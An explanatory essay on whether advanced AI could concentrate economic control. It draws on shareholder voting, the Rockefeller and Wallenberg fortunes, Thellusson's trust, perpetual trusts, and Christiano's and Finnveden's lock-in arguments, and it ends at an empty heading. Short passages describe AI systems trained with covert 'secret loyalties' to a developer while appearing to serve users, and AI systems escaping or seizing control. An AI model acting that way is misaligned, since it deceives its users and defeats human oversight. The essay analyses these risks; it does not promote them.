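# Whether advanced AI could concentrate economic control in a few actors, and what would limit it

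## What economic control is, and what has limited it

Economic control is the power to decide how to use productive resources such as factories, land, computers, money and people's working time. So far no private person or company has held that power over more than a small part of the world economy. Even the owners of very large fortunes and firms could attend to only so much, needed other people to carry out their orders, and eventually died. If advanced AI removes those limits, one person or a small group might come to direct a large share of what the world produces.

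In *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours treats such concentration as one of the world's most pressing problems, but calls the economic routes to it "quite speculative". The article is about power of every kind, which is broader than economic control. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. A general or a censor may have plenty of this power but direct very little production.

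### Owning, directing and consuming

The person who owns an asset is often not the one who decides what happens to it or the one who spends the proceeds.

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, controls most of the company's votes but owns a small part of it. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg holds 99.8 percent of the Class B shares, which give him 60.8 percent of all votes. Based on the share count in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), he owns about 13.5 percent of the company. The other shareholders own the rest but cannot outvote him. Some have tried to phase out the two share classes, but Meta still has both. The sponsor of a shareholder proposal in PRI's database of investor resolutions, *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, estimates that recent attempts won a majority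 among independent shareholders.

Someone who saves through an index fund is in the opposite position, getting the gains and bearing the losses while the fund's manager, by default, casts the votes. The fund buys a slice of every company in an index such as the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. Three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold 15 to 16 percent of the S&P 500 and are the top shareholders in over three quarters of its companies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026). Some savers can now take back a little control by picking a voting policy for their shares, though this is far from running a company. More than 80,000 Vanguard investors did so in 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025). BlackRock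 has opened a similar choice to clients with $3.96 trillion, nearly half of its index equity assets.

Control is also distinct from consumption. Zuckerberg also votes 639,347 Meta shares that belong to CZ Biohub, a research charity, but he has no financial interest in them and cannot spend their value on himself. An owner's personal spending hardly matters for control, except that it uses up the fortune.

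A few big shareholders could direct companies even if savers do not, but they don't necessarily do so. According to figures from *The network of global corporate control* (2011), repeated in *How on Earth* (2019), 737 shareholders had the potential to control 80 percent of the value of 43,000 transnational companies. These shareholders have no common plan, and 49 of them are mutual funds, which often vote with a company's management instead of steering it. *The network of global corporate control* cites research in which Fidelity's fund voted against management only 33 percent of the time. Recent voting records show a similar pattern. In contests for board seats at some 3,000 American companies, Vanguard backed just 8.6 percent of the candidates who challenged the sitting board, State Street 11 percent and BlackRock 14 percent, according to Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big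 Three*.

*Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) explains a more general difficulty: control has to be estimated, even when shareholdings are known. A holder with 20 percent of a company's shares may have almost full control if thousands of small investors hold the rest, but almost none if one rival holds 51 percent. Any single figure for "who controls the economy" therefore rests on assumptions about how much control a shareholding gives, which the figure doesn't show.

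### How to measure concentration

For a firm, the best measure is its value added as a share of world output. Value added is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. The notes to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* define gross domestic product (GDP) as the sum of the value added by all producers, adjusted for some taxes and subsidies, so a firm's value added is part of GDP. Revenue can't be treated the same way because it counts the same goods again each time one firm sells them to another.

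Companies with similar revenue can make very different profits. In the 2026 Fortune Global 500, which ranks companies by revenue, the drug distributor McKesson and Google's parent Alphabet each had about $403 billion. McKesson made a profit of $4.8 billion and Alphabet $132 billion, according to the table in Sina Finance's *重磅！2026《财富》世界500强排行榜（搜索版）* (2026). McKesson passes most of its revenue on to the companies that make the drugs.

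Firms seldom publish their value added, so most comparisons use revenue instead. 80,000 Hours states that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, and supports this by dividing Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by $110 trillion, which gives 0.6 percent. Amazon now has the highest revenue, at $717 billion, which is also 0.6 percent of the $118.2 trillion that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* gives for world output in 2025. Amazon's value added must be well below that, so the statement holds by a wide margin. If each of its roughly 1.5 million workers costs the company $60,000 a year, wages plus its profit of $78 billion come to about 0.14 percent of world output, and interest, taxes and depreciation would add somewhat more.

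Figures for large firms as a class need the same care. *The Fortune Global 500 gets top-heavy—and more powerful than ever* (Brady, 2026) equates the 500 companies' revenue of $43.1 trillion with two thirds of the world's GDP. The correct ratio is a little over a third, as Fortune's own ranking page says. Even a third overstates the companies' share of output, because many of them sell to one another.

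80,000 Hours also states that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP. At market exchange rates, the United States is now slightly above that, with 25.5 percent in 2026 ($32.64 trillion of about $128 trillion), according to the IMF forecasts in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). China has about 17 percent. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences between countries, China led in 2025 with 19.6 percent and the United States had 14.6 percent, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). "About a quarter" is a fair summary of the upper bound. A country is also not a single decision-maker. Millions of firms and households produce American output, and no one in the federal government directs more than a fraction of it.

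A person's economic control is usually measured as their wealth divided by national income. This ratio is useful for comparing fortunes from different centuries, but it divides a stock (what a person owns at one moment) by a flow (what a country earns over a year). A fortune of $1 trillion, about what 80,000 Hours gave for the three richest men combined, equals 0.85 percent of a year's world output. But that fortune took decades to build, and at a return of 5 percent it yields $50 billion a year, or 0.04 percent of world output. The ratio also rises with share prices, even if the owner directs the same businesses as before.

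The Gini coefficient summarises inequality across a whole population in one number. It is the average gap in income (or wealth) between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the overall average. It is 0 if everyone has the same and approaches 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is useful for comparing countries but poor at detecting extreme concentration. If a fraction *p* of people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, it is 1 − *p*. In a world of eight billion people, it would be about 0.9999 if a million people owned everything equally and only about 0.0001 higher if one person did, even though those two worlds would be very different politically.

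### What has held control down

An owner's control is limited partly by how much one person can know, decide and check (the *attention limit*). Someone who owns a hundred companies has to leave most decisions to managers. This creates the *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you want when you cannot see everything they do. A manager may pad a budget, hire a friend or avoid a risk that the owner would have taken.

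The *lifespan limit* is the limit that death puts on how long one person can accumulate and direct wealth. If a fortune grows at 5 percent a year while the world's total wealth grows at 3 percent, its share of the total rises 2.6-fold in fifty years and almost sevenfold in a hundred, but few people have even fifty years to accumulate wealth.

The *succession limit* is the loss of control when a fortune or firm passes to heirs, managers or foundations. These successors may have different aims from the founder, or less skill. Heirs also divide among themselves what one person held.

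The need for other people's cooperation has also limited economic control. Large undertakings have needed many willing workers. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Workers can strike, resign, leak information or quietly ignore an order, and so can people near the top. Stead and Hobbs note that company leaders have had to rely on boards and senior executives, much as heads of state rely on generals and officials, and any of these people may turn on the leader.

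Competition also limits economic control, because high profits attract rivals and because customers and suppliers can go elsewhere. Finally, the state can tax a fortune, regulate a company, break it up or seize it.

These outside limits partly support each other, so losing the dependence on workers could also weaken the state as a limit. Democratic governments serve their citizens because voters can remove them, but 80,000 Hours argues that they also have an economic motive, since healthy, contented people work better and pay more tax. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, that motive would weaken, and the government might become reluctant to act against them.

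### What AI could change

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own toward a goal someone has set. How much of a business today's agents can run has to be tested by experiment, but agents are relevant to nearly every limit above. An owner could use thousands of them to read reports, make routine decisions and check one another's work, which would loosen the attention limit. Agents that keep following a founder's instructions would not retire as managers do, or have different tastes as heirs might. 80,000 Hours makes this point about politics, arguing that a government of AI systems could preserve a dictator's values permanently after the dictator dies.

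The dependence on workers would disappear last, and perhaps only with *full automation*, when machines can do all the work people do, at lower cost. Full automation would also affect who gets paid. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends around half of GDP, or roughly $50 trillion a year, on human labour. Most of the rest is the *capital share*, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. Automation could raise this share a lot if machines and workers are *gross substitutes*, meaning that when one becomes more plentiful, its share of total income rises.

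A higher capital share would move income from workers to owners, including everyone who saves in an index fund, but it would not by itself concentrate control. For one person or a small group to direct a large share of output, their wealth would also have to grow faster than other owners', or they would have to control other people's capital, as fund managers and founders with special voting shares do now. Competition could work against this, because if several developers stay close together at the frontier and sell their models widely, most people will have access to similar capabilities.

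Most arguments on this subject also assume that AI systems do what their operators want. 80,000 Hours discusses one way this could fail, "secret loyalties", in which a developer or an infiltrator trains a system to serve them covertly while it appears to serve its user. If an owner ran a business empire through such systems, whoever trained them would have the real control.

If the systems obey nobody, no human will have control. AI systems might seize it, or people might hand over one decision after another until no person could take them back. The principal-agent problem would then return in a far worse form, because owners could neither understand nor dismiss their agents. 80,000 Hours sees no clear line between such outcomes and concentration in human hands. Doubts about obedience could also limit concentration beforehand, because firms that distrust their AI systems will deploy fewer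 of them, and a person hoping to take control through AI has to consider that the AI might act against them.

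## Rockefeller and the Wallenbergs: what happened to great fortunes when their founders died

John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, was richer relative to the American economy of his day than almost anyone before or since. His descendants are still rich but direct only a tiny part of the country's economy. The Wallenberg family, however, has controlled some of Sweden's largest companies for five generations. A founder's death alone therefore can't explain why the Rockefellers kept so much less control.

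### Standard Oil and the 1911 break-up

Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. By 1878 it controlled about 90 percent of the nation's petroleum, according to the history magazine American Heritage, and in 1882 he reorganised it as a trust, which let one central office direct companies in several states. Competition then weakened its position. By the time the Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1911, its share of American refining had fallen below 70 percent, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that considers the ruling a mistake. Oil discoveries in Texas had helped rivals such as Texaco and Gulf Oil grow, and Royal Dutch Shell had entered the American market after the repeal of a tariff in 1909.

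The Court ordered Standard Oil to split into 34 companies. Shareholders received shares in the successors, so Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, now owned about a quarter of each new company. The split made him much richer. The Cato Institute puts his wealth at about $300 million in May 1911 and over $900 million by the end of 1913. Nobody has settled why it grew so much. Economists have tested several explanations and found no support for them, including that investors foresaw the boom in gasoline and that the market had undervalued a company whose shares Rockefeller kept off the stock exchange.

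The break-up of Standard Oil in 1911 affected control of the business more than its owners' wealth. William Burton, a chemist at what became Standard Oil of Indiana, had worked on a refining process that more than doubled the gasoline from a barrel of crude. Executives at headquarters thought it "foolhardy" to build the process at full scale, and Burton got permission only after the Indiana company became independent. Before the break-up, headquarters could block such a project anywhere in the group. Afterwards, the managers of each of the 34 companies made their own decisions, although the companies still had the same owners, who could have voted together.

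Rockefeller's fortune was about $1.35 billion in 1918, or 2 percent of US GDP, according to *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015). Two percent of US GDP in 2026 would be about $630 billion.

Rockefeller gave much of his money away while he was alive. He founded the University of Chicago in 1890 and what is now Rockefeller University in 1901, and he put $100 million into the Rockefeller Foundation soon after its start in 1913. In all, he gave away roughly $540 million. He passed nearly as much to his son, mostly between 1917 and 1922, so when he died in 1937, aged 97, his estate was only about $26 million.

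*America's Decabillionaire Families*, a Forbes ranking (Chang, Chung and colleagues, 2024), put the Rockefeller family's fortune at $10.3 billion in early 2024, shared among at least 200 people. The total was about 0.035 percent of US GDP, or about $50 million per person on average. The Rockefeller Foundation had another $5.3 billion and gives away about $175 million a year. Even Rockefeller Capital Management, which manages some of the family's money, is mostly owned by a hedge fund.

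### Why the heirs do not own the economy

If the $1.35 billion fortune of 1918 had grown as fast as American output, it would have been worth about $560 billion in 2024. It could in principle have grown much faster, because American shares returned roughly 10 percent a year over that period with dividends reinvested, while output grew by less than 6 percent a year in current dollars. An owner of a broad portfolio could have taken out about 4 percent a year for taxes, gifts and living expenses and still kept the same share of the economy. With nothing taken out, the fortune would have grown to more than $30 trillion, though a fund that large would have had to buy so much of the market that it could hardly have earned the ordinary return.

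A rich family can easily lose more than 4 percent of its fortune a year. Arnott and colleagues list ten ways this happens, among them investment fees, bad investments, income and estate taxes, charity, lawsuits and spending. To illustrate how quickly these losses add up, they assume that each costs 1 percent a year, which turns a 5 percent annual return into a 5 percent loss and halves the fortune every 14 years.

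The number of heirs, also on their list, works differently. Dividing a fortune among children doesn't change the family's total wealth, but it splits up control unless the heirs agree to vote together. The du Ponts, whose ancestor started making gunpowder in 1802, still had $18.1 billion in 2024, but Chang and colleagues count at least 3,500 of them, for an average of about $5 million each. Only one sits on the board of the chemical company DuPont.

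Holding a broad portfolio was also hard for most of the twentieth century. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in a June 2026 conversation with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch. A small fraction of the companies of a hundred years ago accounts for most of the value created since, so a family that missed those few would have stagnated. With index funds, Patel suggested, Rockefeller's heirs could have grown their wealth with the economy and would be trillionaires by now. (The figure above shows that this is too high: growth at the economy's pace would have given the whole family a little over half a trillion dollars.)

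Patel thinks the period when anyone could own a share of the whole economy through index funds may already be over, because so much of the gain from AI goes to private companies. Trammell replied that indexing is still fairly easy, since private firms make up well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and the leading AI developers will probably list their shares before long. He thought the problem worth watching but guessed that indexing would keep getting easier for more people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality under full automation, Trammell gives more weight to the opposite trend, noting that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

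The lack of index funds can't fully explain why rich families fell behind the market, because they also fell behind after such funds became available. Arnott and colleagues followed the families on the first Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans, from 1982 to 2014. A passive investor with 60 percent in the S&P 500 and 40 percent in bonds would have multiplied their money 28-fold before taxes and spending. The Forbes families' wealth grew about sixfold on average. The sixfold figure is net of taxes, gifts and spending, so the gap reflects those as well as poor investing.

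Later in the 2026 conversation, Patel asked why some greedy titan of industry would not keep accumulating machines forever. Imas answered that titans have historically built libraries, as the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie did, and Patel replied that this is "because they die". An owner near the end of life can leave the fortune to children, who usually manage it worse, or to a foundation. Trammell calls such events *dissipation shocks*. He argued that some people in the past did want to accumulate without limit, but their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

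Imas argues that most people want admiration more than capital, and that each additional billion is less useful to its owner. If so, owners would give a lot away even if they lived much longer. Rockefeller's life supports both sides. He founded the University of Chicago at about fifty, with almost half his life still ahead of him, but made his largest gifts after he was seventy. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because Imas conceded that a few exceptions might be enough to concentrate wealth. One owner who never stops accumulating could outgrow many who do. Whether the most patient savers would end up with everything depends on how an automated economy works.

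### How fast large American fortunes have shrunk

Arnott and colleagues wrote their paper to dispute economist Thomas Piketty's prediction that inherited wealth would come to dominate. They combined the Forbes lists with older lists of the richest Americans from 1918, 1930, 1957 and 1968. Relative to GDP per person, the ten richest families of 1918 lost 5.3 percent of their wealth a year until they dropped off the lists, a rate that halves a fortune in 13 years. For the top ten of 1930, 1957 and 1968, the halving times were 10, 13 and 8 years.

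The losses also grew with each generation. Among people who had been in the top 30 of the Forbes list, founders lost 1.1 percent a year relative to the rest of the list, the second generation 3.2 percent and the third 6 percent. This fits the idea that a founder's talent is hard to inherit, although later generations also divide the money among more heirs.

These numbers overstate how fast families become poor. Any group chosen for being at the very top will tend to fall back, even if nobody makes a mistake. The lists also record individuals or small groups of relatives, so a fortune can drop off them because many cousins share it. The paper finds that the Rockefellers' wealth fell 97 percent relative to average incomes between 1918 and 2014, but it counts only the roughly $3 billion held by David Rockefeller, the one member still on the list. Counting the whole family's $10.3 billion in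 2024 gives a fall of about 93 percent. The du Ponts had no one on the list after 1999, yet they held more in total than the Rockefellers.

A larger problem is that families can lose ground on a list of rich people without losing ground in the economy. Families from the 1982 list held 39 percent of the wealth on the 2014 list, and Arnott and colleagues take the other 61 percent as evidence that newcomers displace old money. But the list's total wealth had grown from about $92 billion to $2.3 trillion. The old families' share was nearly $900 billion, almost ten times what everyone on the 1982 list had owned, while American output grew only about fivefold in current dollars. Their combined wealth therefore nearly doubled relative to the economy, even though most of them had dropped off the list. A few fortunes accounted for most of the gain, above all that of the Waltons of Walmart, with $140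 billion. Some of the others belonged to founders who were still alive and working, such as Warren Buffett. The typical fortune on the list did fade, but that is weak evidence about concentration if a handful of exceptions grow this much.

Newer evidence suggests that the top has also become more stable. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, linked parents, spouses and children on the lists from 1985 to 2020, so that a fortune passing to a widow counted as the same fortune. They then measured how well a family's rank predicted its rank five years later, on a scale where 1 means the order stays the same and 0 means the earlier rank does not help predict the later one. This correlation rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to above 0.7 in the 2010s. The 50 richest families' share of the wealth in the data rose from about 35 percent to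 almost 55 percent, and fewer new families entered the top 50 and top 100. Part of the change could come from better data, since Forbes may have missed or misjudged more fortunes in the early years, and part from higher death rates among the rich of the 1980s. Five years is also short compared with a generation. Still, these results make it doubtful that the half-lives from the twentieth century will hold in the twenty-first.

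### When an heir takes over the firm

A founder's death may harm the business as well as divide the shares. Comparing firms that pass to a relative with firms that hire an outsider isn't enough to measure the harm, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, a family may be more likely to pass a business to an heir when it is doing well, which would make heirs look like better managers than they are.

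*Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2007) used data on Danish firms to estimate how family succession affects profits. Departing chief executives were more likely to hand over to a relative if their first child was a boy. A child's sex is a matter of chance and shouldn't otherwise affect a firm's profits, so if firms with firstborn sons do worse after the handover, the difference can be attributed to the additional family successions. By this method, appointing a relative reduced operating profit as a share of assets by at least 4 percentage points. The reduction was largest in fast-growing industries, industries with highly skilled workers and relatively large firms.

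That is a big effect when compounded over decades. A firm that earns 10 percent on its assets and reinvests everything grows about 17-fold in thirty years, while one that earns 6 percent grows less than sixfold. But the estimate comes from firms where the sex of the first child changed the decision, most of them much smaller than Standard Oil. It may not hold for a dynasty that can choose among dozens of relatives and train them for years. It also measures the effect of having an heir as chief executive, which a family can avoid without selling the company.

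Many families do keep their fortunes together. The descendants of the founders of Cargill, a grain company started in 1865, own about 88 percent of it, but no family member has been chief executive since 1995. The family-owned candy maker Mars has had outside chief executives since 2001, according to Chang and colleagues. Some families have even reversed the division of ownership. In 1998 two grandchildren of the founder of Kohler, which makes toilets and faucets, reportedly bought out 300 shareholders to bring the company under their branch of the family. But the Pritzkers, who own Hyatt Hotels, sued one another for years and agreed in 2005 to split their fortune.

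Family control is common even among large companies. Bennedsen and colleagues reported around 2006 that founders or their descendants controlled 35 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, and that outside the United States, families controlled over 53 percent of listed firms worth at least $500 million. But most of these families control one company each, which is far from directing a large share of an economy. The Wallenbergs have come closer to directing such a share than almost any other family in a rich democracy.

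### How the Wallenbergs kept control

André Oscar Wallenberg founded Stockholms Enskilda Bank in 1856. The bank acquired stakes in industrial companies, and in 1916 the family set up a holding company, Investor, to hold many of these stakes. In 1917, André Oscar's son Knut and his wife Alice, who had no children together, created a foundation to support Swedish research and education and gave it a large part of their fortune.

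This foundation is now the largest owner of Investor, with about 20 percent of the capital and 43 percent of the votes. Together with the family's smaller foundations, it has just under a quarter of the capital and about half of the votes. The difference between capital and votes comes from Investor's two classes of shares, one with a full vote per share and the other with a tenth of a vote. Investor holds large stakes in companies such as the engineering groups ABB and Atlas Copco, the bank SEB and the telecoms company Ericsson.

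Each step in this chain adds control without adding capital. Investor has roughly 9 percent of Ericsson's capital but close to a quarter of its votes, again because some shares carry more votes than others. The foundations own about a quarter of Investor's capital, so their indirect stake in Ericsson is about 2 percent, yet through Investor they control the largest block of votes in the company. They can't dictate Ericsson's decisions, since another Swedish holding company also has a large block, but few decisions about its board could pass over their opposition.

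The arrangement protects against most of what shrank American fortunes. A foundation has no heirs, so nobody divides its shares and no inheritance tax falls due when a Wallenberg dies. Family members can't sell the shares to pay for a divorce or personal spending. Giving also reduces the fortune less than it did the Rockefellers', because the foundations give away most of their income but keep the shares that produce it. The Rockefeller Foundation, in contrast, sold its oil shares over time and became a diversified investor that controlled no company.

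The Wallenbergs have also been careful about who leads. A few members of each generation get the important positions, usually after military service and jobs elsewhere, and the rest have no claim to them. Those chosen mostly chair boards and leave professional managers to run the companies, the job in which the Danish evidence suggests relatives do the most harm.

The Wallenbergs' succession plans have not always worked. Marc Wallenberg, the expected successor, took his own life in 1971, shortly before the family's bank merged with a rival, and the merger weakened the family's control of the bank. His brother Peter, whom few in Swedish business had expected to lead, took over when their father died in 1982. Peter strengthened the group again, but a less able brother might have lost control of it.

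Public consent also matters, because Swedish law allows shares to carry unequal votes and exempts the foundations from most tax in return for their grants, and parliament could end either. The model has not spread far beyond Sweden, which produces only about half a percent of world output.

### What a founder cannot pass on

The Wallenbergs show that succession limits concentrated control less than the Rockefeller case suggests. A founder can keep a holding whole, avoid most taxes at death, retain voting control with little capital and have outsiders manage it. All the tools for this existed by 1917. Rockefeller's holding broke up largely because a court split the company and he preferred to give his money to medicine and universities.

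Death puts a stricter limit on the founder's own judgement. André Oscar Wallenberg's descendants have kept control of the family's capital, but they have used their own judgement to move it into industries that didn't exist in his lifetime. A will or a perpetual trust can forbid a sale, but a living person has to decide whether to enter a new market, and each generation must find someone able and willing to take on that role. The foundations also have to pay out most of what they earn, so they preserve the holding better than they enlarge it.

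Trammell argues that if AI gives people more control over the wealth they leave behind, the shocks that used to break up fortunes could disappear. An AI agent that shared a founder's aims could use judgement in new circumstances, which written instructions cannot do. But this would help the founder only if those aims included keeping the fortune together. Rockefeller's did not, and he made most of his gifts himself, while he was in good health and no heir was forcing him to.

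## Peter Thellusson's will and perpetual trusts: control after the owner's death

A trust lets a founder leave instructions for managing a fortune, which trustees have to follow after the founder's death even if the heirs want something different. The London merchant Peter Thellusson used one to keep his money growing for generations, and the size it might reach alarmed Parliament.

### A fortune left to grow

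Thellusson, the son of a Swiss banker in Paris, came to England in 1760 with a legacy of £12,000 and made his money in banking, shipping finance and Caribbean sugar. When he died in 1797 he was worth about £800,000, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010). He left modest sums to his widow and six children and put the rest, around £600,000, into a trust.

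The trustees had to reinvest all the income in land. The trust would end only after the deaths of nine people, who were Thellusson's sons and the grandsons alive or already conceived when he died, including unborn twins. The trustees would then divide everything among the eldest male descendants of his three sons, so nobody alive in 1797 could inherit it.

The family went to court within nine months. The case report includes an estimate that the fund would exceed £19 million if it earned 5 percent a year and the last of the nine lived another seventy years. *Winged Riches*, a Times editorial reprinted in 1859, cited earlier forecasts as high as £32 million. British national income in the 1860s was about £800 million a year, so £19 million would have been a little over 2 percent of it, close to Rockefeller's share of American GDP in 1918.

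Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, disliked Thellusson's will but ruled in 1799 that it was valid. Months later he brought a bill to Parliament to prevent similar wills. Lord Hawkesbury, who also supported the bill, warned that so much property in one person's hands could endanger the state. The Accumulations Act 1800 limited how long a trust could accumulate income, for example to the founder's lifetime or to 21 years after the founder's death. Parliament did not apply the Act to Thellusson's will.

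The last of the nine died in 1856, 59 years after Thellusson. At 5 percent a year, £600,000 would have grown to almost £11 million by then. The estate was actually worth little more than £500,000 in 1859.

The forecasts were too high partly because they assumed too high a return. In 1831 Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor, put the estate's income at nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, which is 3.3 percent of £600,000. Even at that rate, the fund should have passed £4 million. If the trustees had saved each year's income without investing it, the fund would have reached about £1.8 million.

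Most of the trust's income went on litigation and poor management. The Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts, would not settle one doubtful point about an estate without taking over the whole estate's administration. The Times described houses in the court's care as windowless and decaying, and called the lawsuit Thellusson's "true heir". When the trust ended, a new dispute began over whether "eldest" meant the senior branch of the family or the oldest man, and the House of Lords chose the senior branch in 1859.

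Thellusson's plan would have failed even if every trustee had been loyal, because his relatives had a strong reason to contest a will that cut them out, and the legal costs of each challenge used up more of the fund.

### The rule against perpetuities and its repeal

Thellusson's will was valid because it complied with the rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed in the late seventeenth century to stop one generation from controlling property indefinitely. A gift to a future owner is valid under the rule only if that owner's right must become definite, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone already alive. The British government's notes to the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 give two examples. A gift to the first of A's children to reach the age of 21 is valid, because any child who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of A's death. A gift to the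 first of A's children to become a doctor was void under the original rule, because that could take longer. Thellusson had tied his trust to the lives of nine living people, so it could not exceed the limit.

Courts had undermined such arrangements before. In *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (2023), Cronan compares today's perpetual trusts with the fee tail, which kept land within a line of descent. Owners escaped it through a legal procedure, the common recovery, that turned the land into ordinary property they could sell.

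Legislators have since relaxed many of these limits. England and Wales abolished the restriction on accumulating income in 2009, except for charitable trusts, and Scotland has followed under a 2024 law. The Scottish Law Commission had argued that the old fear of huge landed estates with political power no longer seemed valid.

Many American states have gone further and allow *perpetual trusts*, which hold wealth under a founder's instructions with no end date. The old rule had in practice limited family trusts to about 90 years, according to the law professor Ray Madoff (ABA Journal, *States’ Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says*). By the end of 2004, twenty states had abolished the rule for trusts. In *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), Sitkoff and Schanzenbach attribute the repeals mainly to a 1986 federal reform that taxed wealth that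 skips a generation, with an exemption that eventually reached $3.5 million per taxpayer. Money placed in a trust under the exemption could stay free of the tax for as long as the trust lasted, so states could attract trust business by allowing perpetual trusts, and banks lobbied them to do so.

The trend continued in 2025, when Minnesota raised its limit from 90 to 500 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Updates to Minnesota Trust Law*.

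Tax savings may explain much of the demand for perpetual trusts. *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff 2006) describes this as the prevailing view among scholars, though others think donors want control for its own sake. If the prevailing view is right, few founders of these trusts share Thellusson's ambition, and the spread of the trusts is weak evidence that many people want to direct a fortune forever.

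A perpetual trust still needs people to run it, and after a few decades none of them has met the founder. Where the founder's instructions leave gaps, trustees might use their judgement to serve the founder's aims, the living beneficiaries or themselves. In many US states they can "decant" a trust, moving its assets into a new one with different terms. New York passed the first such law in 1992, according to FA Magazine (2026).

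Courts can override a founder as well. John M'Culloch, a Scottish landowner, left his heirs a small allowance and ordered trustees to spend the rents of his estate on more land for sixty years after he and his wife died. In 1752 the judges unanimously struck the arrangement down because it would let the living starve to make a later generation rich. In 2010 the Scottish Law Commission proposed giving courts a general power to alter old trusts when circumstances had materially changed.

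### Christiano: people were the resource nobody could own

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that fortunes faded for a more basic reason, which AI could remove. He starts with a simple model in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. Owners who spend end up with a smaller share than owners who reinvest, until very patient owners hold nearly everything and their shares stop changing. In this model, someone who received 1 percent of all resources could keep 1 percent for a very long time.

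History has not followed this model. Christiano thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, mostly because people are the most important resource and the wealthy do not control the next generation. Children do not reliably share their parents' values. Most income goes to workers, so someone with 1 percent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 percent of world output. Governments also tax or confiscate large incomes, and the aims a fortune serves change a little each time it is passed on.

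Full automation would change each of these conditions. The machines' makers could choose their values. Someone who owned 1 percent of all resources would also own about 1 percent of the machine workers, and so receive what they earned. A founder could design a manager that shared the founder's aims and copy it indefinitely. Christiano expects that machines might win political representation in some states, where those that shared an owner's values could vote against redistribution.

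The point about political representation is the weakest. A state would have to give votes to AI systems whose owners had chosen their opinions, and other voters would have good reason to oppose this. Without those votes, taxation would limit an automated fortune as much as any other.

In the model, owners also tend to keep their shares of wealth more than enlarge them. A patient owner gains what impatient owners give up, but neither of two equally patient owners gains on the other. Christiano describes a "crystallization of influence", which could leave wealth spread among thousands of owners if wealth was spread that way at the start. He calls the outcome plausible but "very far from certain".

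Christiano's explanation only partly fits Thellusson's case. The fund did not need a share of wages to grow, since even a 3.3 percent return would have multiplied it almost sevenfold. It failed because other people captured the return. Christiano argues that such losses need not matter, because an owner of 1 percent of everything also owns 1 percent of whoever gains from them. Thellusson owned no share in his opponents' lawyers, but an owner with a broad portfolio in an automated economy might own part of the companies whose AI systems argued the case. A broad portfolio would not offset taxes or confiscation in this way, because nobody can buy shares in the state.

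### Could AI systems keep a founder's goals unchanged?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes in more detail how machines could pursue fixed goals for very long periods. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI good and cheap enough for full automation.

An AI system could spend a long time learning what a founder wanted, including in unusual cases, and then answer questions about situations the founder never imagined. Its operators could store copies in many places and compare them, identifying a damaged copy by its differences from the majority. With enough copies, the chance of an undetected error becomes tiny, even over millions of years.

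Keeping the stored goals intact is easier than acting on them. An AI system that runs a business has to keep learning, which might change its aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unaltered copy for every major decision, giving several copies the facts in different orders to see whether they agree, and having fresh copies supervise experienced ones. If an argument kept causing disagreement, the institution could avoid it.

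The system would not have to match the founder perfectly to do better than people. Suppose each human successor keeps 90 percent of what the previous one intended. After three successions, 73 percent of the founder's intention is left, and after five, 59 percent. An AI system that captured only 80 percent at the start but never had to hand over would be closer to the founder from the third succession on. (The percentages are invented, but any steady loss per handover gives the same pattern.)

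Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that instructions can be stored than that AI will obey them. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to make advanced AI reliably pursue intended goals, though they expect that enough time and effort would solve the version of the problem needed here. Holden Karnofsky, who had used lock-in in a longer argument about the importance of this century, was less sure. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among that argument's weakest points and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

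A bigger obstacle to applying the argument to a private fortune is that a private estate has competitors. The claim about millions of years concerns an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have set up and given the means to defend itself. Such an institution could ban rival AI systems, so it could run slow and expensive checks on its own systems without falling behind. If a private estate keeps resetting its managers, or refuses to consider new ideas because they might change the managers' goals, it will probably earn less than owners who take those risks. An estate that isn't already dominant therefore has to give up some growth to stay faithful to its founder.

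### How an AI executor might have handled Thellusson's estate

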